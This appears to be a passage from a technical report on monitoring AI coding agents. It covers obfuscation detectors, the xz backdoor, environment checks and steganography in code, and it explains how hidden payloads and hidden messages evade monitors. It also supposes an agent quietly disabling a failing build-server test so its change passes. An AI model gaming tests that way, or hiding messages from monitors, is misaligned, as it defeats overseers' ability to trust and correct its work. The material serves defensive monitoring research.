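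Commercial antivirus products also flagged harmless programs that had been packed. The researchers took 613 programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10, packed them with the commercial packer Themida, and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. Of these programs, 564 were each flagged by more than ten products. In a larger test, six products that used machine learning to analyze files without running them flagged between 67% and 92% of packed harmless programs, depending on the product and the packer.

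These errors can also distort the likelihood ratio. Researchers often use VirusTotal's verdicts to decide which files count as malware. If the antivirus products flag harmless programs for being packed, some of those programs are counted as malware, and packing looks more typical of malware than it is.

### Two kinds of error in JavaScript detectors

Detectors can miss malicious code as well as raise false alarms. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of Obfuscation* (Ren, Qiang and colleagues, 2023) trained four detectors of malicious JavaScript on 10,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious scripts. It tested them on 5,000 other scripts, first unchanged and then after each of six transformations, including minification. The table gives the error rates before transformation and the average across all six afterwards.

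| Detector | Harmless scripts flagged | Malicious scripts missed |
|---|---|---|
| CUJO | 13.5% → 80.4% | 0.3% → 1.9% |
| JAST | 0.2% → 21.5% | 0.2% → 5.9% |
| ZOZZLE | 0.6% → 0.6% | 0.6% → 10.0% |
| JSTAP | 0% → 0.5% | 0.5% → 22.3% |

On obfuscated scripts, the malware detectors CUJO and JAST mostly raised more false alarms, while ZOZZLE and JSTAP mostly missed more malware. Minification alone, the most common legitimate transformation, made JSTAP miss 29.4% of malicious scripts. So we can't assume that a monitor's detector will flag code more often when it is unreadable.

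The researchers then deliberately biased the training data. When only the malicious training scripts were obfuscated, each detector flagged at least 80% of obfuscated harmless scripts. When only the harmless training scripts were obfuscated, each detector flagged at least 67% of unobfuscated harmless scripts and missed between 46% and 86% of obfuscated malware. The detectors treated obfuscation as a sign of whichever class had been obfuscated in training.

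Training and testing on the same kind of obfuscation removed most of the errors, but testing on a different kind brought them back. Replacing the hand-designed features with those from CodeBERT and two related neural models of code didn't help either. With these models, average false positive rates on transformed scripts were between 69% and 78%.

Ren and colleagues also submitted scripts to VirusTotal and tracked the results from eight antivirus products that had done well on the unchanged malware. On average, these products missed 0.8% of the malware before transformation and between 34% and 51% afterwards. They raised almost no false alarms on harmless scripts, except that four products flagged over 13% of those protected by a technique that stops code from working if someone reformats it. With packed Windows programs, by contrast, false alarms were the main problem. The scripts dated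 from 2015 to 2017 and the researchers applied the transformations themselves, so the exact rates may not hold for current malware. In both studies, though, a detector's errors on obfuscated code depended heavily on the examples used to build it.

### Coding agents and rules written for attackers

AI agents produce a kind of harmless activity that hardly existed when security companies wrote many of their rules. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes seven days of alarms in June 2026 from the company's security software on customers' Windows machines. Activity started by coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, set off the alarms.

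More than five years ago, Sophos wrote a rule to catch malicious commands in PowerShell, a Windows command language, that used a certain way of formatting text as mild obfuscation. Agents now write commands with similar formatting. Programmers also format text for ordinary reasons, such as inserting a file name into a message, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of intent. Sophos has since tightened the rule to reduce false alarms from agents, but it doesn't give the number of alarms or the rule's false positive rate.

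Sophos gives percentages for broader categories, based on the number of machines affected. Among rules that block activity, 56.2% of alarms concerned accessing credentials, such as stored passwords, and 28.8% concerned executing commands or programs. Among rules that only record activity, 38.5% of alarms concerned evading defences, 34.0% concerned command and control (the kind of communication attackers use to direct a compromised machine), and 11.1% concerned execution.

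Many of the credential alarms came from a rule against decrypting login data stored by a browser. In one case, Claude Code was automating a browsing session with GStack, a popular add-on. GStack ran a PowerShell command that decoded Base64 text, decrypted it and encoded the result again. Sophos judged the command almost certainly harmless but thought blocking it was right.

In another case, Codex tried to download the Python installer with certutil, a Windows certificate tool that attackers often use to fetch files. After Sophos's software blocked several attempts, Codex switched to bitsadmin, another built-in tool that attackers often use, and the software blocked that too. The installer was the genuine one from python.org. Sophos says that switching methods after a block used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, but that harmless agents now do it routinely.

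In a less clear case, Cursor tried to place a script in the Windows startup folder. Sophos couldn't establish why because it didn't have the script's contents.

The percentages describe how the agents' alarms were divided among categories. Calculating a false positive rate would also require the total amount of harmless agent activity, including activity that raised no alarm, and calculating a likelihood ratio would require the same counts for harmful activity too. The data cover only seven days and one company's Windows customers, which is too little to establish a trend, and Sophos calls them a first pass. The cases are good evidence that some rules which once fired almost only on attacks now also fire on harmless work. The likelihood ratio for those rules has therefore fallen, by an unknown amount.

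### The complexity of agents' code

Agents may also change what counts as normal complexity. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. It compared how much each group changed over the same months, so that trends affecting both would cancel out.

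He et al. measured cognitive complexity, a score that rises with branching and nesting, and estimated that adopting Cursor raised it by 41.6%. In a second model, with stronger controls for growth in the codebase, the estimated increase was 9%. The score is a total for the whole project, so it can rise just because there is more code, even if no function becomes harder to read. For a monitor that examines one function or one change at a time, 9% is probably the better guide. They also point out that complexity measures were designed for human-written code and may not suit the patterns that AI produces.

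In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied the same method to agents that submit whole changes on their own. Code complexity rose by about 35% in 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool, and by about 43% in 117 projects that had already used AI code editors. In the second group, complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent arrived, so the agents may not have caused all of that group's increase.

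The increase also varied with how teams set up their tools. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, reanalysed these projects according to whether they contained files of instructions for AI tools, such as coding conventions. Where an agent was the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53% without such files and by 27% with them. The files may not be the cause of the difference, because careful teams are more likely to write them and may also review code more thoroughly.

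Individual changes by agents look more ordinary than these project totals suggest. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 accepted pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from agents with the same number from people. Most of the differences were small, and the agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely.

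Agents also differ from one another. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) searched pull requests from five agents and from people for risky patterns, such as passwords written into the code. At least one appeared in 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests, 4.6% of people's and 1.6% of Cursor's. Claude Code's code was also the most deeply nested. Its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 96 for Cursor and 52 for people. This difference in size probably explains part of the gap.

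One of these patterns, running text as a program, is particularly relevant because obfuscated scripts often need it to run what they have decoded. It is usually done with a function called `eval` or `exec`. Kraishan found it in 0.8% of people's pull requests and 0.2% of agents'. The fourfold difference is uncertain because the counts are small, about 10 and 15 pull requests respectively.

If it holds, a baseline taken from human code would make a monitor too lenient here. Suppose that 10% of harmful changes run text as a program. The likelihood ratio would be 12.5 against harmless human changes but 50 against harmless agent changes. For the formatted PowerShell commands in Sophos's data, a human baseline would instead make the monitor too suspicious. No single correction to the human baseline can fix both errors. A monitor needs to count how often each signal appears in the ordinary work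 of the agent it is watching, and count again when the model changes. The agents in Kraishan's data date from December 2024 to July 2025, and current ones may write quite differently.

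## What hidden code does when it runs

The obfuscated version of `total` spells the name of Python's addition method, `__add__`, backwards, but a tool that logged every method the function called would still record `__add__` once for each price. Comparing the code with the log would reveal the indirection. A reviewer could also tell from the log that the hidden operation is harmless, which no measure of entropy, branching or syntax could establish.

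### Comparing text with behaviour

*Hiding in Plain Site* (2020), by Shaown Sarker and others, turned this comparison into a test for JavaScript. To read a cookie, contact a server or change what the visitor sees, a script on a web page has to use functions and properties that the browser provides. The researchers logged which of these each script used, then checked whether they could find the same uses by reading the script. They treated any use they could not find this way as obfuscated.

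The log came from a modified copy of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. *VisibleV8* (Jueckstock and Kapravelos, 2019) describes the modification, which records each use of a browser function or property, the script responsible, and where in that script the use occurred. The modification works inside the browser's JavaScript engine, where scripts have trouble noticing it. Many earlier tools instead wrapped browser functions in extra code that ran on the page itself, and some scripts detected the wrappers and changed their behaviour. *Monitoring JavaScript with VisibleV8* (Jueckstock, 2020) points out that wrappers also require someone to list in advance what to watch.

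A second tool then reads the script without running it and tries to account for everything in the log. Suppose the log shows that a script read the page's cookies, small pieces of data that often keep a visitor logged in. The script might have done so in any of these ways:

```javascript
document.cookie;
document["coo" + "kie"];
document[pick(5)];
```

A tool can easily find an access to `document.cookie` when the name is written out or split, as in `document["coo" + "kie"]`. But in `document[pick(5)]`, `pick` might look up item 5 in a list that the script decodes and shuffles while running. If the tool can't work out that `pick(5)` produces `"cookie"`, it will miss the access, whether or not anyone meant to hide it.

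Researchers looked for hidden calls on the 100,000 most popular websites. Of the sites they managed to visit, 95.90% had at least one script with a hidden call. They also found that `eval`, which runs text as code, was no longer the main method of obfuscation. *Nowhere to Hide* (Ngan, Konkialla and Shafiq, 2022) summarises the five families of techniques that had overtaken it. In the most common, the script keeps the names of the functions it uses in one list and fetches them by position. The others pass a number or code word to a function that returns the right name or makes the call. A monitor that searched only for `eval` would miss all five, but a reader can recognise most of them by the many calls that go through one small function with a meaningless argument.

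### Hidden calls in honest code

The 95.90% figure is hard to reconcile with the 0.67% of scripts that Skolka and colleagues classified as obfuscated on popular sites. Part of the difference comes from counting sites instead of scripts. If every site loaded 50 scripts, each with an independent 6% chance of containing a hidden call, about 95% of sites would have at least one. The criteria also differ, because Skolka and colleagues classified whole scripts by style, while a single hidden call is enough to count here.

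A hidden call on a site is therefore almost no evidence that the site is harmful. Most of these popular sites are presumably harmless, so even if every harmful site had a hidden call, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1 / 0.959, or 1.04.

Some calls are hidden only because the tool reading the script isn't good enough. *Fakeium* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024) describes a simulated browser that runs a script and supplies a stand-in for any function the script calls. The paper compares the browser's logs with the output of a tool that only reads code, using the 1,000 most-installed Chrome extensions and 4,135 JavaScript libraries. The two methods found calls in 9,032 files, and 57% of those files had at least one call that only the simulated browser found. Google bans obfuscated code from the store that supplied the extensions, so most of these gaps probably have ordinary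 causes. For example, a program might give a browser function a shorter name and call it by that name, which the code-reading tool then fails to recognize.

Even hidden contact with a server is common in ordinary code. The reading tool found about 1,700 uses of `XMLHttpRequest`, an older way for scripts to fetch or send data, and running the files revealed 546 more. So a reviewer has to check which call is hidden and whether the program needs it.

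In August 2024 the security company Checkmarx found dozens of malicious npm packages that imitated `noblox.js`, a library for working with the game platform Roblox. Moreno and colleagues obtained the installation script from one of them, but automated reading of the code gave no useful sign of what it did. They then ran the script with stand-ins for the modules that control files, networking and other programs. It unpacked its payload, downloaded a program from GitHub, saved it under a random name and added entries to the Windows registry, which stores system settings. None of this has an evident purpose in installing a library for a game platform.

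Running code also works well against heavier obfuscation. Moreno and colleagues wrote a script with ten function calls and obfuscated it at several strengths. The reading tool found all ten calls at the low setting, five at medium and two at high, while the simulated browser found all ten every time. The simulated browser averaged 70 milliseconds per file, so a monitor could run something similar on every change an agent submits.

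### Undoing the obfuscation

A monitor can also recover hidden calls without running the whole program. *JSHint*, by Sarker, Schulz and colleagues, describes a tool that searches the syntax tree for small pieces of code it can evaluate to a fixed value, such as a number or string. The tool replaces each piece with its value and repeats the process, since one replacement may make another possible. The same method would turn `"__dda__"[::-1]` in the obfuscated `total` into `"__add__"`, revealing the addition.

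The researchers obfuscated malicious scripts at three strengths with a popular free tool. They counted how many of the original browser calls remained visible before and after running JSHint. They also gave both versions to JAST, one of the malware detectors that Ren and colleagues tested.

| Obfuscation | Calls visible, before → after JSHint | Malware missed, before → after JSHint |
|---|---|---|
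| Renamed variables, escaped characters | 35% → 95% | 9.3% → 0.5% |
| The same, plus strings moved to a shuffled list | 31% → 94% | 9.0% → 1.1% |
| The same, plus control-flow flattening | 31% → 94% | 8.1% → 2.7% |

Control-flow flattening cuts a program into blocks and puts them in a loop that chooses which block to run next. JSHint restored about as many calls in flattened code as in unflattened code, but the detector missed more malware when the code was flattened, presumably because its structure remained strange.

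These results are somewhat optimistic. JSHint failed on 17% to 29% of the obfuscated scripts in the first experiment, mostly because it ran out of time, and the averages exclude those scripts. The detector had also trained on the original versions of the same malware, so it would probably miss a larger share of unfamiliar malware. The experiment measured only missed malware, so it doesn't show whether restoring calls would reduce false alarms on harmless obfuscated code, which is just as important for monitoring.

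The experiment also provides a rare estimate of how often real malware hides its calls. Before training the detector, Sarker and colleagues used JSHint to remove malicious scripts that were already obfuscated. The tool revealed new calls in only 518 of the 3,407 scripts it could process, or 15%. The true share may be higher, because the tool failed on 348 others and can't restore every call. Still, much of this malware apparently called browser functions openly, so finding no hidden calls is weak evidence that a script is safe.

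Zhou, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *From Obfuscated to Obvious*, combine reading and running in a tool named JSIMPLIFIER. It works in three stages:

1. It repairs broken syntax and mixed character encodings, which make many other tools crash.
2. It simplifies whatever it can by reading the code, runs selected fragments in a sandbox, and puts the results back into the text.
3. A language model replaces meaningless names with descriptive ones and tidies the layout.

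The second stage must handle expressions such as `+!![]`. In JavaScript, `[]` is an empty list, which counts as true, so `![]` is false and `!![]` is true. The plus sign converts true to the number 1. An author can write a whole program with only six different punctuation marks by chaining such conversions. Unit 42's *JSFireTruck* documents a campaign that planted such code on legitimate websites. Zhou and colleagues, who use the campaign as a case study, report that it infected 269,552 web pages in one month.

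JSIMPLIFIER handled all 20 obfuscation techniques in the researchers' catalogue and produced correct output for every harmless script they had obfuscated for testing. On a separate benchmark that combined several techniques, it cut code length, counted in operators and operands, by 88.2%, compared with 78.9% for an earlier tool, Synchrony. Four language models rated JSIMPLIFIER's output on real malware 467% more readable on average.

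Shorter code isn't necessarily faithful to the original, so the correctness test matters more to a reviewer than the ratings do. The descriptive names are a model's guesses. If the model names a function `sendDiagnostics`, a reviewer still has to check what the function sends. Zhou and colleagues also exclude code that needs an external decryption key. Closer reading won't reveal what such code does, but a reviewer can ask for the key or reject the change.

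Deobfuscation also helps when a run produces too little information. Check Point Research's *Breaking the Seal* examines malware compiled from JavaScript into bytecode, the engine's internal instructions. Running it showed which processes and system functions it used, but not the logic behind them. The analysts had to decompress the bytecode, translate it back into something like source code, and remove the obfuscation.

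### What a run leaves out

A log shows only what happened during one run. A program with 20 independent yes-or-no conditions has more than a million possible combinations, and a monitor can try very few of them. Some browser extensions do nothing until the user accepts a privacy policy, or work only on certain websites. In Moreno and colleagues' comparison, the reading tool found an average of 43 calls per file, while the simulated browser found 8. The researchers believe this was mainly because much of the code never ran. The simulated browser also crashed on 38% of the extension files and 17% of the libraries, but it kept what it had logged before crashing.

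*FV8* (2024) describes a JavaScript engine that forces programs down branches they would not normally take. This can expose an action that runs only on a particular date or website. But forcing branches can also combine conditions that never occur together in real use, so a reviewer has to check whether the action could really happen.

A more common remedy is to analyse the code's text as well as run it. Ngan and colleagues tested this on a detector of fingerprinting, in which a website identifies visitors by the distinctive features of their browsers. The detector has one classifier that analyses a script's code and another that analyses a log of its behaviour, and it flags a script if either classifier does. The researchers collected 21,617 scripts from 1,000 websites and obfuscated them with four tools. Some tools made the code classifier miss fingerprinting scripts, but the behaviour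 classifier still caught them. Obfuscation caused no significant rise in false alarms.

Overall accuracy was 99.8%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 97.5%, because only 543 of the scripts did any fingerprinting. Ngan and colleagues also treated the detector's verdicts on the original scripts as the correct answers, so the experiment shows that obfuscation rarely changed those verdicts but doesn't show how often they were right.

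### Code that checks where it is running

Sometimes a run misses an action because the code looked at its surroundings and held the action back. Environment checks of this kind are also a routine part of honest programming. Programs test which operating system they are on because file names and commands differ between systems. Many also test for a build server, a machine that automatically compiles and tests each change. Such servers commonly set a variable named `CI`:

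```python
if os.environ.get("CI"):
    progress_bar = False
```

Nobody watches a progress bar on a build server, so this program turns it off. Another program might use nearly the same condition for a very different purpose:

```python
if not os.environ.get("CI"):
    send(read_saved_logins())
```

A program can send saved logins to someone but never do so on the machine that tests it. A search for `CI` would flag this program, but it would also flag a harmless one that checks for `CI`. A reviewer can tell them apart by looking at what code each check controls and whether the program has any stated reason to run it.

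Checks for automated browsers are very common too. Jueckstock and Kapravelos found code on 29% of the 50,000 most popular websites that looked for at least one of nearly 50 signs of such a browser. Sites have honest reasons to check, such as keeping automated visits out of their advertising figures. The researchers also saw many scripts test whether something had replaced a built-in browser function, often to find out which features they could use. One script from an advertising network checked the function `document.write` and, if something had altered it, inserted its content into the page another way. Both branches added content to the page, which is normal for an advertising script.

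The JSFireTruck scripts checked whether the visitor had come from a search engine, which is equally ordinary, since many sites record this to learn how people find them. SC Media reports that if the visitor had, the scripts covered the whole page with the attacker's site or one hosting malware, so the visitor could click on nothing else. The check also made the attack harder to notice, because a site owner who typed in the address would see a normal page.

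Filtering by browser type is similarly ambiguous. Websites use it to send phones a smaller page, and *Sunlight for Darcula* (2025) describes a phishing service, with more than 20,000 associated domains, that uses it to avoid analysis.

The stated reason for an AI agent's change is usually easy to find, because someone assigned the task. If the task was to correct a date calculation, new code that checks whether it is running on the build server needs an explanation. The explanation may not be a hidden payload. The agent might have switched off a failing test on that server so that its change would pass, which the reviewer also needs to know.

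A monitor can also run the program twice, changing only the condition the code checks, and compare the logs. An extra connection to an unknown server in one run is harder to explain than a missing progress bar. The comparison works only for conditions the monitor knows about and can imitate.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

The backdoor in xz, which Freund exposed on 29 March 2024, combined environment checks with a split payload. Each part was where a reviewer would expect something like it.

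Most of the payload was in two of the project's test files, `bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz` and `good-large_compressed.lzma`. Compression software has to open good files and reject damaged ones, so xz's developers need samples of both. People can't read compressed data by eye, and they don't expect a deliberately corrupt file to open. High entropy would not have stood out among compressed files either.

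A line in a build script called `build-to-host.m4` activated the payload. The line was in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source code that Linux distributions often build from, but not in the public repository. That difference would have alarmed few people, because release archives routinely include generated build files. As Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) put it, looking at the repository "doesn't reveal anything amiss". GitHub's automatically generated source archives seem to have lacked the line too, since GitHub makes them from the repository.

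When someone built xz from a release archive, the line started an obfuscated script. If certain conditions held, the script changed the build instructions to extract code from a test file and run it. That code put the backdoor into liblzma, the compression library that other programs load. The conditions included some that build scripts often check, such as a 64-bit Intel-compatible processor, Linux and a particular compiler. The script also checked that the build was producing a Debian or RPM package, the two main formats for distributing Linux software. Freund thought this requirement was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

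The backdoor targeted the SSH server, which lets people log in to a computer remotely. The server doesn't use liblzma directly, but Debian and several other distributions modify the server to work with systemd, which manages a system's background programs, and a systemd library loads liblzma. Once loaded, the backdoor redirected a function the server uses to check login keys. Freund had not worked out exactly what the replacement did, but thought it would probably allow unauthorised access or let an outsider run code.

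At this stage the environment checks were much harder to explain innocently. The backdoor acted only if the program that had loaded it was the SSH server at its usual location, and it tried to detect some debugging tools. A compression library may well need to check the type of processor, because some calculations have faster versions for certain chips, but there is no reason for it to check whether an SSH server has loaded it or whether someone is debugging it.

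Freund discovered the backdoor after noticing that SSH logins on a test version of Debian were using a lot of processor time and that valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, was reporting problems. An attempt to log in as a nonexistent user took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. During the extra time, the backdoor was searching the names of functions in memory.

At first the slowdown disappeared when Freund started the server by hand, because the backdoor checked its environment before activating. Freund worked out which conditions it required and could then switch it on and off. Under those conditions, printing the server program's help text took about 0.5 seconds. It took about 0.01 seconds when Freund also set `TERM`, a variable that describes the user's terminal. A fiftyfold difference from a setting that should hardly matter is strong evidence of a hidden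 check. Freund then recorded the program's execution path with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for the point where the two recordings diverged.

The compromised versions had been out for only about a month, and most distributions that had adopted them had done so only in pre-release versions. But the backdoor was discovered only because one person was curious about a half-second delay, and a faster one might have escaped notice for much longer.

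### Reviewing linked files and changes

The parts of the xz backdoor looked wrong only when seen together, so a reviewer looking for a split payload has to follow data from file to file. The reviewer can start with files that people can't read, such as compressed data, images or compiled code, then list every program that opens each one and check whether that use is expected. Tests should read test files, but in xz 5.6.0 only the build process used the two that held the payload.

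An unused test file is weak evidence of deliberate obfuscation by itself, because developers often delete a test and forget its data. A release archive that differs from its repository is also weak evidence. A build script that runs code extracted from an unused test file is much stronger evidence, because an honest project would very rarely need one, though one case isn't enough to estimate a likelihood ratio for that combination.

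As with a minified file, the reviewer can also rebuild a release from the repository and compare it with the published archive. This would have exposed the extra line in xz. Generated files will cause some harmless differences, so the project should record which tools and versions produced them. This check is also useful whenever an agent prepares a release or submits a compiled file, because what people install may not match the reviewed source.

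A contributor's history of changes can reveal as much as the code. After the release of version 5.6.0, the backdoor caused valgrind errors and crashes on some systems. Someone using the same account worked around these problems, discussed the "fixes" on public mailing lists, and replaced the hidden code for version 5.6.1. A reviewer might have accepted each change as routine maintenance, but together they showed several weeks of work to keep the backdoor running. This led Freund to think that the contributor was probably involved, rather than the victim of a stolen account.

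Delalande (2024) replied to Freund on the mailing list the same day and asked for extra scrutiny of recent Linux kernel changes that involved the same person. GitHub then disabled the xz repository, which broke the links to the evidence, and Patrakov (2024) posted new links to a surviving copy. Investigators can't rely on a public repository staying available, so a monitor should keep its own record of every change.

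Reading every possible combination of changes is impractical, since 100 changes form 4,950 pairs. Tracing how data moves between changes narrows the search to those that affect one another, such as one that adds a file and another that reads it months later. With AI agents, the monitor also has to know which changes came from the same agent. The account name alone doesn't reliably show this, because several agents may share one account, or one agent may work through many separate sessions. The record should show which model wrote each change, in which session, and for what assignment.

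## Concealment in code that looks ordinary

The xz backdoor hid its payload in files that people cannot read by eye, and those files were something reviewers could find. An author can also hide things in readable code, either by encoding a message in the choice between equally good ways of writing a line (steganography) or by planting a flaw that looks like a mistake.

### The prisoners' problem

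Researchers still define steganography using a scenario from *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984). Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but a warden reads every letter between them. Encryption would keep the plan private but show the warden that they have something to hide, so they need letters that look ordinary and still carry the plan.

*Steganalysis of Hydan* (Blasco, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes a passive warden, who inspects each letter and forwards it unchanged, from an active warden, who alters letters slightly to spoil any hidden content. A monitor of an agent's code is passive if it only reads the code and active if it rewrites the code before anyone else sees it.

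The capacity to carry a hidden message has to be taken from some other use. Suppose the prisoners add check bits to each letter so that the warden cannot forge one. Simmons explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that they can use some of these bits for a secret message without affecting the visible letter, but they lose the same number of bits of protection against forgery. With 20 check bits, a forger who guesses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. If ten of the bits carry a secret, the forger succeeds about once in a thousand.

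When an AI agent hides a message in code, Bob, the recipient, might be another agent that reads the same repository, or the same model in a later session with no memory of this one. If the program itself has to act on hidden data, it must contain a routine to extract that data, which a reviewer can look for, as with invisible characters. A message for another agent needs no such routine in the program, because the other agent decodes it.

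### How much a detector must miss

Cachin's definition of secure steganography, from 1998, compares two probabilities for every possible text x. C(x) is the chance that an author with nothing to hide writes it, and S(x) is the chance that an author with a hidden message does. The relative entropy between the two is

D = Σ C(x) log₂ (C(x) / S(x))

and a method is ε-secure if D is at most ε bits. When D is 0, hiding a message makes no text more or less likely, so a detector that sees only the text can do no better than guess.

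A small ε limits every possible detector. Sorting texts into "pass" and "alarm" cannot make the two kinds of author easier to distinguish than the full texts do, so the relative entropy between the detector's results for each kind is also at most ε. Suppose a detector never raises a false alarm and misses a share β of the texts with messages. Ordinary texts then always pass, while texts with messages pass with probability β, so the relative entropy between the results is log₂(1/β). Since this is at most ε, β is at least 2^−ε. At ε = 0.1, such a detector misses at least 93% of messages.

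Accepting some false alarms improves detection only a little. At the same ε, a detector with a 1% false positive rate can have a detection rate of at most about 10%, so its alarms have a likelihood ratio of at most about 10.

These limits apply to a single text. Relative entropy adds over independent texts, so 50 texts at ε = 0.1 total 5 bits. A detector that examined all 50 together might miss as few as 3% of the authors who hide messages this way. An agent that hides something in every change is therefore much easier to catch than one that does it once.

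### Choices that carry information

Programming languages offer many ways to write the same thing. Here are two ways to write the line that adds a price to the total:

```python
result = result + p    # could stand for 0
result += p            # could stand for 1
```

A program with sixty such choices can carry 60 bits if the author normally uses both forms equally often. That is enough for seven characters of text at eight bits each. Most programmers have habits, though. If the author normally picks one form 90% of the time and has to keep up the habit, each choice carries only

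0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.469 bits

and sixty choices carry about 28 bits, or three characters.

An author who ignored the habit would use each form about 30 times, while a reviewer would expect 54 uses of one and 6 of the other. The message could then be 32 bits longer, but the relative entropy would also rise to 32 bits. At that level, Cachin's bound guarantees the author only a chance of less than one in a billion of escaping a detector that raises no false alarms. Just counting the two forms would expose the change if the monitor knew the author's habit.

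### Hydan

*Hydan*, a 2004 tool by El-Khalil and Keromytis, hid messages in compiled programs by choosing between processor instructions that have the same effect. For example, adding 50 to a number gives the same result as subtracting −50, so the addition can stand for 0 and the subtraction for 1. The tool replaced instructions only with equivalents of the same length, which kept the program's size and behaviour unchanged. It encrypted each message first, so the message's bits looked random. El-Khalil and Keromytis suggested using the tool for secret communication, and also to mark each customer's copy of a program or store a digital signature in it.

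On average, the tool could hide one bit in every 110 bits of code. A 210-kilobyte program with 158 kilobytes of code had room for 11,766 bits, or about 1,470 characters.

Compilers vary their choice of instructions much less than people do. In 592 programs from the OpenBSD operating system, El-Khalil and Keromytis found that several common instructions always appeared in one form and never in an equivalent one. A single unusual form could therefore reveal a hidden message. They calculated that keeping to the normal proportions of each form would cut Hydan's capacity on OpenBSD by a factor of 5,099, to one bit for every 66 kilobytes of code, or two bits in the same 158 kilobytes. On Windows XP, whose compilers vary their choices more, the capacity would be one bit per 1.24 kilobytes, or about 127 bits in the same space, enough for an encryption key.

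Blasco and colleagues built a detector from these habits. They measured how often each form appeared in 1,261 ordinary programs from Ubuntu, a version of Linux. For a new program, the detector compares the observed count O of each form with the expected count E, using the chi-square statistic:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The researchers left out eight groups of instructions whose proportions vary among ordinary programs. With the remaining groups, clean programs' scores averaged 0.0006. The average rose to 151 when messages filled 40% of a program's capacity and to 299 when they filled 80%. The detector correctly classified all 1,063 clean programs and all 2,126 altered copies.

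The test was easy for the detector because the clean programs came from the same system as the ones it learned from. A program built with a different compiler might have set off a false alarm. The researchers also didn't test short messages. They expected messages hidden only in the eight omitted groups to escape detection, though this would leave just 35% of the original capacity. A second detector that learned the usual proportions in those groups might catch many of these messages, because an even mix of 0s and 1s would often change the proportions.

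A language model's habits in source code are much less regular than a compiler's, and they change with the project, the instructions and the model version. A monitor could compare an agent's code with earlier code from the same model, but only if that earlier code is known to be clean. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, identify the same circularity in language models' written reasoning. They also note that strange wording can be a harmless effect of training, while a hidden message can look entirely normal. The mix of equivalent forms in an agent's code, whether usual or unusual, is therefore only weak evidence about whether the code contains steganography.

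### What language models can hide

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 found that language models can hide short messages in ordinary text when told to, but not reliably. Anwar and colleagues called the ability "nascent" and noted that performance falls as the task becomes more complex. They also described models that learned during training to disguise forbidden words, without being taught how.

Models vary greatly in their ability to recover hidden messages. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash to hide private messages in answers to everyday questions, and collected 7,200 answers. When all three models tried to read the same 158 hidden messages, Gemini recovered 157, GPT 19 and Claude one. Gemini had written 153 of the answers containing those messages, but it also did best on the other kinds of hidden message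 in the comparison.

Most evaluations count a message as hidden only if another model, or another copy of the same model, can read it back. Tailor and colleagues also used an ordinary program to check whether the message was in the text. In 168 answers, the program found a message that the reading model had missed. In 706 answers, 675 of them from Gemini, it found the message in a pattern that the instructions had not specified.

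A model can recover a hidden message without fully decoding it. When the researchers changed one letter of a hidden message, Gemini still returned the original in 44 of 58 cases, probably because it was partly guessing at a sensible word.

These experiments used prose rather than code, and the models were instructed to hide something, so the results do not show how often an agent would hide something without being asked. All three models were also smaller and cheaper than the best their makers offered, so the results are better evidence of what models can do at a minimum than of their limits.

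Anwar and colleagues suggest that a monitor give the same text and task to the suspected receiver and to a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the secret code, then compare how much the text helps each. They call the difference the steganographic gap. In one experiment, a text full of code words raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points. It raised the accuracy of a model that knew half the code words by 37 points, so (52 − 37) / 52, or 29%, of the useful information was hidden from that model. For a model that knew none of the code words, 92% was hidden.

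The method doesn't need a record of what normal text looks like. But a monitor has to guess which task the message is for, because the same text can show a large gap on one task and none on another. The monitor must also be able to rerun the receiver safely. It will miss a message that matters only weeks later.

### Rewriting code into a standard form

An active warden can remove hidden information without detecting it. If a program converts both forms of a line into one, the author's choice between them no longer carries information. El-Khalil and Keromytis conceded that Hydan could not resist this, since anyone can overwrite every place where it might store a bit without breaking the program. For compiled programs, the simplest remedy is to recompile the reviewed source with a trusted compiler, which then determines every such choice.

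Programmers already use formatters, which standardize the spacing, line breaks and often quotation marks in source code. Running one on every change takes almost no effort, but it leaves many other choices alone, including how an addition is written, the names of variables, the wording of comments and the order of functions. Five functions can appear in 120 different orders, enough to encode six bits of hidden information, and there is seldom a normal order to compare them with.

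Stricter rules would remove more of these choices but make the code harder to read. Sorting functions alphabetically would erase any message hidden in their order, but it would also separate functions that belong together. Replacing every name with a standard one would erase anything hidden in the names, but many obfuscators do the same thing to make code hard to read. A project could keep the original for people and give other agents only the rewritten copy, but those agents would lose the helpful names and comments.

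Rewriting can also break the program. For example, a tool that simplified compensated summation using ordinary algebra would remove the correction for rounding error. Tests catch some of these mistakes, which makes rewriting safer for code than for prose.

Anwar and colleagues measured the effect of rewriting on prose, which is relevant to code because comments and change descriptions are prose too. They trained a model to hide each applicant's nationality in summaries of loan applications, and to decide loans from those summaries. The correct decision depended on nationality, and the model was always right before any rewriting. A second model then rewrote the summaries, either gently or aggressively.

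| Where the message was | Accuracy after gentle rewriting | Accuracy after aggressive rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Choice of words or grammar | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 95–100% |

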